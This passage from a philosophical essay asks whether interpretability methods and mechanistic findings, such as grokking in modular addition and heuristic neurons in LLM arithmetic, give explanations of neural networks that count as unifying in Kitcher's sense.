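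Erasmus and Brunet do not answer this directly. They concede that derivations outside E(K) may advance "our understanding" less, but do not say which kind of understanding they mean. If they mean the objective kind, then complexity can cause a loss of understanding that no amount of training would restore to the reader. They could still insist that objective understanding is a benefit of some explanations, not what makes them explanations. That position is coherent and fits their distinction between explanations and good explanations, but a follower of Kitcher cannot hold it.

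### The reply they did not make

Erasmus and Brunet could have rejected unificationism. Prasetya foresaw this and cited two of its critics, Victor Gijsbers and Michael Shaffer, but noted that the other four models have critics too.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. One argument that it is not sufficient concerns asymmetry, a problem that Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, had already called fatal to Kitcher's theory. The known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, so we can derive an object's size by calculating backwards from its final state instead of forwards from its origin and later changes. Because the backward pattern yields as many conclusions and is just as strict, unifying power cannot explain why we prefer to explain the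 later state by the earlier one.

Gijsbers also has an argument about self-explanation. Any pattern in E(K) can be replaced with one that derives each of the original's conclusions from itself, and whose filling instructions admit only those conclusions. The replacements are as few and as strict as the originals and yield the same conclusions, but they explain nothing. Kitcher's ban on gerrymandered predicates may give him a defence, since "is a conclusion of that other pattern" is an odd filling instruction. Gijsbers, however, considers the 1989 theory as vulnerable as the earlier version.

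These arguments would do little for Erasmus and Brunet. The objection is that Kitcher admits too many derivations, and the DN model does not exclude the shadow derivation either. Erasmus and Brunet need the claim that unification is not *necessary* for explanation. Gijsbers supports that claim with the example of Max Planck, who explained the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies by postulating quanta of light, although the postulate broke many connections that physicists had drawn from the wave theory. Gijsbers concludes that unification gives us a reason to *believe* an explanation's premises and has no stronger link to explaining. The example is not decisive, because quantum theory went on to unify a great deal, and Kitcher allows for explanations that belong to the store of beliefs people would rationally come to adopt. But if Gijsbers's conclusion is right, a derivation from true premises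 about a network can explain the network's output however little it unifies, which is what the first reply requires.

Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, objects that we lack the computing power to compare whole systems of belief for simplicity, or even to check them for consistency. If explaining required this, nobody could explain anything. Kitcher can reply that a derivation may belong to the best set without anyone having proved that it does, and that in practice he compares only small parts of the explanatory store. Shaffer also points out that a system with few basic principles may be incomprehensible, for instance if it traces everything to one inscrutable power.

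Shaffer's alternative would be worse for Erasmus and Brunet than Kitcher's theory is. Shaffer holds that explanation is local and comes in degrees, which seems to suit their view, but adds that people must be able to grasp the explaining theory, and no one can grasp eleven million weights.

The account of another unificationist, Gerhard Schurz, would help Erasmus and Brunet more. His *Unification and Explanation* (2014), a reply to Gijsbers and other critics, treats explanation as a prototype concept, whose typical features include causality, unification, and showing that the event was to be expected given the laws. On this view, a derivation that unifies little could still be an explanation, though an untypical one.

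## Second reply: interpretability methods bring unification

The second reply concerns AI research as a whole. Erasmus and Brunet allow that there may be "no Newton or Darwin of AI", but say that researchers use the same methods on many different networks, which is what unification requires.

One of their examples is gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, which repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They call it an argument pattern that people can use to analyse many systems. Another is ResNet-18, the design of the mammogram classifier, which engineers also use to sort ordinary photographs into about a thousand categories. Decision trees can approximate many different networks. A partial interpretation, which usually keeps the explanandum and simplifies the rest, can shorten an explanans that is already in E(K). They conclude that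 interpretability methods achieve "at least a modicum of unification" for current research.

### Kitcher's remark about AI

In support, Erasmus and Brunet quote a passage in which Kitcher mentions AI and connectionism, an older name for the neural-network approach. They say he "gestures toward the role of networks in unification". The passage is an endnote to his statement that science uses the same patterns of derivation again and again. In it, he says that something other than formal logic might capture this idea better, and that two colleagues had recommended work in AI and connectionism for the purpose. Kitcher was therefore considering networks as a tool for philosophers to describe patterns of thought, not discussing whether anyone can explain a network's output. The "machinery" he hoped others would streamline was his own theory of explanation, but Erasmus and Brunet apply the phrase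 to interpretability methods.

The endnote could also help Erasmus and Brunet because, if logical derivation represents unification poorly, a method might unify without being a pattern of derivation. But they would then need another account of when two uses of a method count as the same way of thinking, and neither they nor Kitcher offers one. The test therefore remains Kitcher's definition of an argument pattern.

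### Methods and patterns of derivation

Gradient descent is a procedure for producing a network and has no conclusion, but one can build an argument pattern from it:

1. The network starts with weights w₀.
2. Each training step replaces the current weights w with w − η∇L(w).
3. Training lasts for T steps.
4. The network ends with weights w_T.

Here L is the error on the training examples, ∇L is the list of slopes showing how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose there is one weight, w, which starts at 1, the error is (w − 3)², and η is 0.1. The slope is 2(1 − 3) = −4, so the first step changes the weight to 1.4. The slope is then −3.2, so the second step changes the weight to 1.72.

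Gradient descent is a good example for Erasmus and Brunet because this pattern fits every network trained this way. It also suits Kitcher's view that knowing a theory involves mastering its patterns, which is why students can memorise Newton's laws and still fail the exercises. But the pattern explains why a network has its weights, and getting from the weights to an output requires a further derivation. More general results about training would also help. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of deep learning's important properties and statistics is now emerging.

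The reuse of ResNet-18 is weaker evidence. Networks of this design share a pattern only if dummy letters replace the weights, and that pattern is loose. Engineers have successfully used the design to classify both animals and breast tissue, but that does not make the pattern stricter.

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, examined a similar case, the spread of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from translation to images, speech and proteins. They argue that most reasons for valuing unification in science do not carry over to machine learning, or do so only under doubtful assumptions. The kinetic theory of gases unified several gas laws by explaining why they all hold, but the spread of transformers explained nothing comparable, because researchers could not say why transformers work so well. A model that performs many tasks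 might use a few shared mechanisms for all of them, or it might amount to many separate models. Only if the mechanisms are shared would explaining one task help much in understanding another.

Fishman and Hancox-Li do accept a lesser benefit, which they call unity of tools. Researchers who use the same architecture can read each other's papers and borrow each other's techniques. Their argument is about architectures, but the distinction also applies to interpretability methods. A doctor can use one stethoscope on hearts and lungs without having a single theory of both. Likewise, LIME might highlight pixels in a mammogram and the income figure in a loan application, and these findings need not be related. Kästner and Crook similarly complain that when many interpretability methods are used separately, the information they yield "will often stand unconnected".

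### Loose patterns

Erasmus and Brunet describe the best set of derivations as the one that explains the most phenomena with the fewest patterns, but they don't mention stringency. Kitcher's informal summary doesn't either, but his definition of unifying power, three pages later, includes it. Leaving out stringency matters because a method can often cover many networks only by being loose.

Take the decision trees. The pattern would be something like this:

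1. Tree T gives the same output as network N for every input in the set S.
2. Input x is in S, and T gives the output y for x.
3. N gives the output y for x.

Any network, doctor or thermostat can replace N, because a large enough tree can reproduce any finite record in which each input has one output. The pattern therefore excludes almost nothing. We could make it stricter by allowing only trees with at most ten questions, each about a feature that radiologists recognise. A derivation that fitted this stricter pattern would be informative about the network, but the pattern would no longer cover networks that sort animals, and it might cover few that sort mammograms.

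### Approximations and true premises

A tree small enough to read usually matches a network only roughly, in which case the first premise above is false. Kitcher requires every premise to belong to K, the set of statements that scientists accept, so this derivation is not acceptable.

We can repair this by stating how large the error can be and deriving a weaker conclusion. Suppose a network calculates the probability f(I) that mammogram I shows dense tissue, and labels the image "dense" if this is above 0.5. A simpler model g gives 0.78 for the same image, and someone has proved that f and g never differ by more than 0.05 on such images. Then f(I) is between 0.73 and 0.83, so the network labels the image "dense". We can no longer derive the exact probability, but the premises are true. If g gave 0.52, f(I) could be from 0.47 to 0.57, and we could not derive the label either.

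Kitcher accepts explanations of this kind. In his example, Venetian gunners ask Galileo why their guns shoot farthest at 45 degrees. The answer treats the cannonball as a point moving through a vacuum above a perfectly flat plain. Kitcher says this explains how real guns behave if we add an assessment of how much air resistance, uneven ground and so on would change the result. The error bound provides the same kind of assessment for the simpler model.

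But the bound has to hold for the image in question. When Erasmus and Brunet introduced approximative interpretation with Fisher, one of their measures of closeness was the integral of the squared difference, which is a kind of average. Suppose the mean squared difference between f and g is 0.0004. Then f and g can differ by 0.1 or more on at most 4% of images, since a larger share would by itself push the mean above 0.0004. But we can't deduce that image I is outside this group. Kitcher counts only deductions as explanations, so the fact that f and g are close on at least 96% of images does not explain the label of I.

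It also matters how people establish the bound. If they run the network on I and compare the result with g, they have already used the output they want to explain, so explaining it with the tree has the same fault as explaining a tower's height by its shadow. They can avoid this by proving the bound from the weights, but then the full derivation contains the weights, and the simple model is only a step in it. If E(K) already contains the derivation from the weights, a separate pattern for trees adds no new conclusions.

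### Following the network's own steps

Even a tree that matched all of the network's outputs might compute them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned, aims for explanatory faithfulness.

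Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression. An equation and a starting position can replace a long record of where a pendulum was at each moment. They count a compression as an explanation only if it aids understanding, so a zip file doesn't qualify. Their view is close to the unificationist idea that explanation reduces the number of brute facts. They concede that their programme depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise.

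Kästner and Crook give an example of what looking inside a network can add. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A tool that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to explain and predict what the model does with other written labels. Kästner and Crook expect some such findings to transfer between models, partly because developers increasingly choose similar architectures. On this approach, the amount of unification depends on what researchers find inside networks, not on how many networks a method applies to.

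### A network that learned to add

The clearest success concerns modular addition, in which we add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers trained on tasks like this may first memorise their examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. They called this *grokking*.

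Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They used remainders after division by 113, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. The network quickly got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

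The network turns each number into angles. For a given frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. It combines these with the values for b using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

and so obtains the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The score for each possible answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of the terms

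cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose a = 100 and b = 20. For the answer 7, a + b − c is 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1. Every other answer from 0 to 112 gives smaller cosines, so 7 gets the highest score.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved it. The 95% is an average, so it does not guarantee the right answer for a particular pair. The average error on the roughly 8,900 held-out pairs was 0.00000024 for the network and even lower for the formula. A single wrong answer would have made either average hundreds of times larger, so both must have answered every pair correctly.

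By Kitcher's standards this is an excellent pattern. It yields thousands of conclusions and is strict, because the scores may depend on the three numbers only through a + b − c. That rules out nearly every table of answers a network could memorise. The evidence for the formula comes from the weights and activations, so supporting it still requires the longer derivation. But the explanandum stays the same and the explanans becomes much shorter, which Erasmus and Brunet said a partial interpretation could achieve.

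### A bag of heuristics

Large language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four of them on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with no extra training in arithmetic. To find which components mattered, they replaced a component's activity with its activity on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to get the answers right.

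Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a general algorithm and memorisation.

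### Freeborn's conditionality thesis

Freeborn uses these two cases to enter Prasetya's dispute with Erasmus and Brunet. He objects that both sides treat neural networks as all alike, when some develop a single general structure and others a patchwork of parts that handle different cases separately. He thinks patchworks are the norm, because large networks can fit the same data in many ways and training, which proceeds by small adjustments, tends to find piecemeal solutions first. Once a network gives the right answers, training does little to reorganise it.

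His *conditionality thesis* is that networks generally unify only when something counteracts these tendencies. He identifies two such conditions in the modular addition case: the task had a simple regularity that the network could represent, and training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. A language model trained on text that includes only a little arithmetic is under no comparable pressure to learn a single rule for it. In a companion paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn calls such systems' understanding "only weakly unifying".

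The evidence for the role of weight decay is good, but it is less simple than Freeborn suggests when he says that a network without it goes on memorising indefinitely. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, the general term for such penalties, but they also cite work by Thilak and colleagues in which grokking arose without an explicit penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes experiments that produced or prevented grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights.

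Freeborn also suggests that language models do arithmetic piecemeal because they break numbers into fragments of text. This cannot explain the bag of heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues used only sums in which each number, including the answer, was a single unit of text for the model. How a model divides up numbers may still matter, since *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that it determines whether models trained on addition from scratch develop periodic structure like that in the modular addition network. When each number was a single unit, several strategies were possible, and the result varied with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

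The contrast between the two cases is also only partial. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows that language models from different families represent numbers with waves of the same dominant frequencies. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features play a part, but only as one piece of a more complex mechanism.

Most importantly, Freeborn asks whether the *inside of a network* is unified, whereas Prasetya disagreed with Erasmus and Brunet about whether *our explanations* of networks are. He acknowledges that his parallel with Kitcher is inexact, since a network does not derive conclusions from accepted beliefs. But he credits Erasmus and Brunet with correctly claiming that some networks learn simple, general structures. They claimed instead that researchers can apply the same methods to many networks.

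A patchwork can have a fairly unified explanation. To explain an answer from a bag of heuristics, we list the neurons that respond to the sum, add up what each contributes to every possible answer, and pick the highest total. The same pattern works for any sum and for all four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. It is looser than the formula for modular addition because each neuron has its own rule. Conversely, two networks may each have learned a single general algorithm but need different explanations because the algorithms differ.

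### Whether mechanisms recur across networks

This happens even with modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes some networks that use the rotation method above, called the Clock, and others that use a different algorithm, called the Pizza. Which one a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

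*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together single out the correct one, much as one can identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. For Kitcher, replacing two patterns with one is a gain, but the new pattern is less strict because it leaves out the steps on which the two differ.

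Results from 2026 on language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a search for *circuits*, the sets of connections responsible for a task, in five models under five kinds of input. Around 90% of the connections that seemed specific to one kind of input appeared in only one of three repeated searches. The connections common to all five kinds were much more stable. On their own, they gave the correct answer 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit did. Much of the apparent variety was therefore in connections around a single mechanism that each model used for all five kinds of input. By contrast, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports cases in which a model used different mechanisms for two versions of the same task, and neither version's circuit worked for the other.

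The answer also depends on what one compares. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, treats recurrence as several questions with different answers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components such as attention heads reused a median of 88.6% of their components from one input to the next by one method, compared with 3.9% for circuits made of single neurons.

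That study also compared two methods of finding circuits, scoring overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical circuits). On the same task, the two methods' circuits of large components overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. This complicates Erasmus and Brunet's reply, because if a method finds similar circuits wherever researchers apply it, some of the similarity may come from the method rather than the networks.
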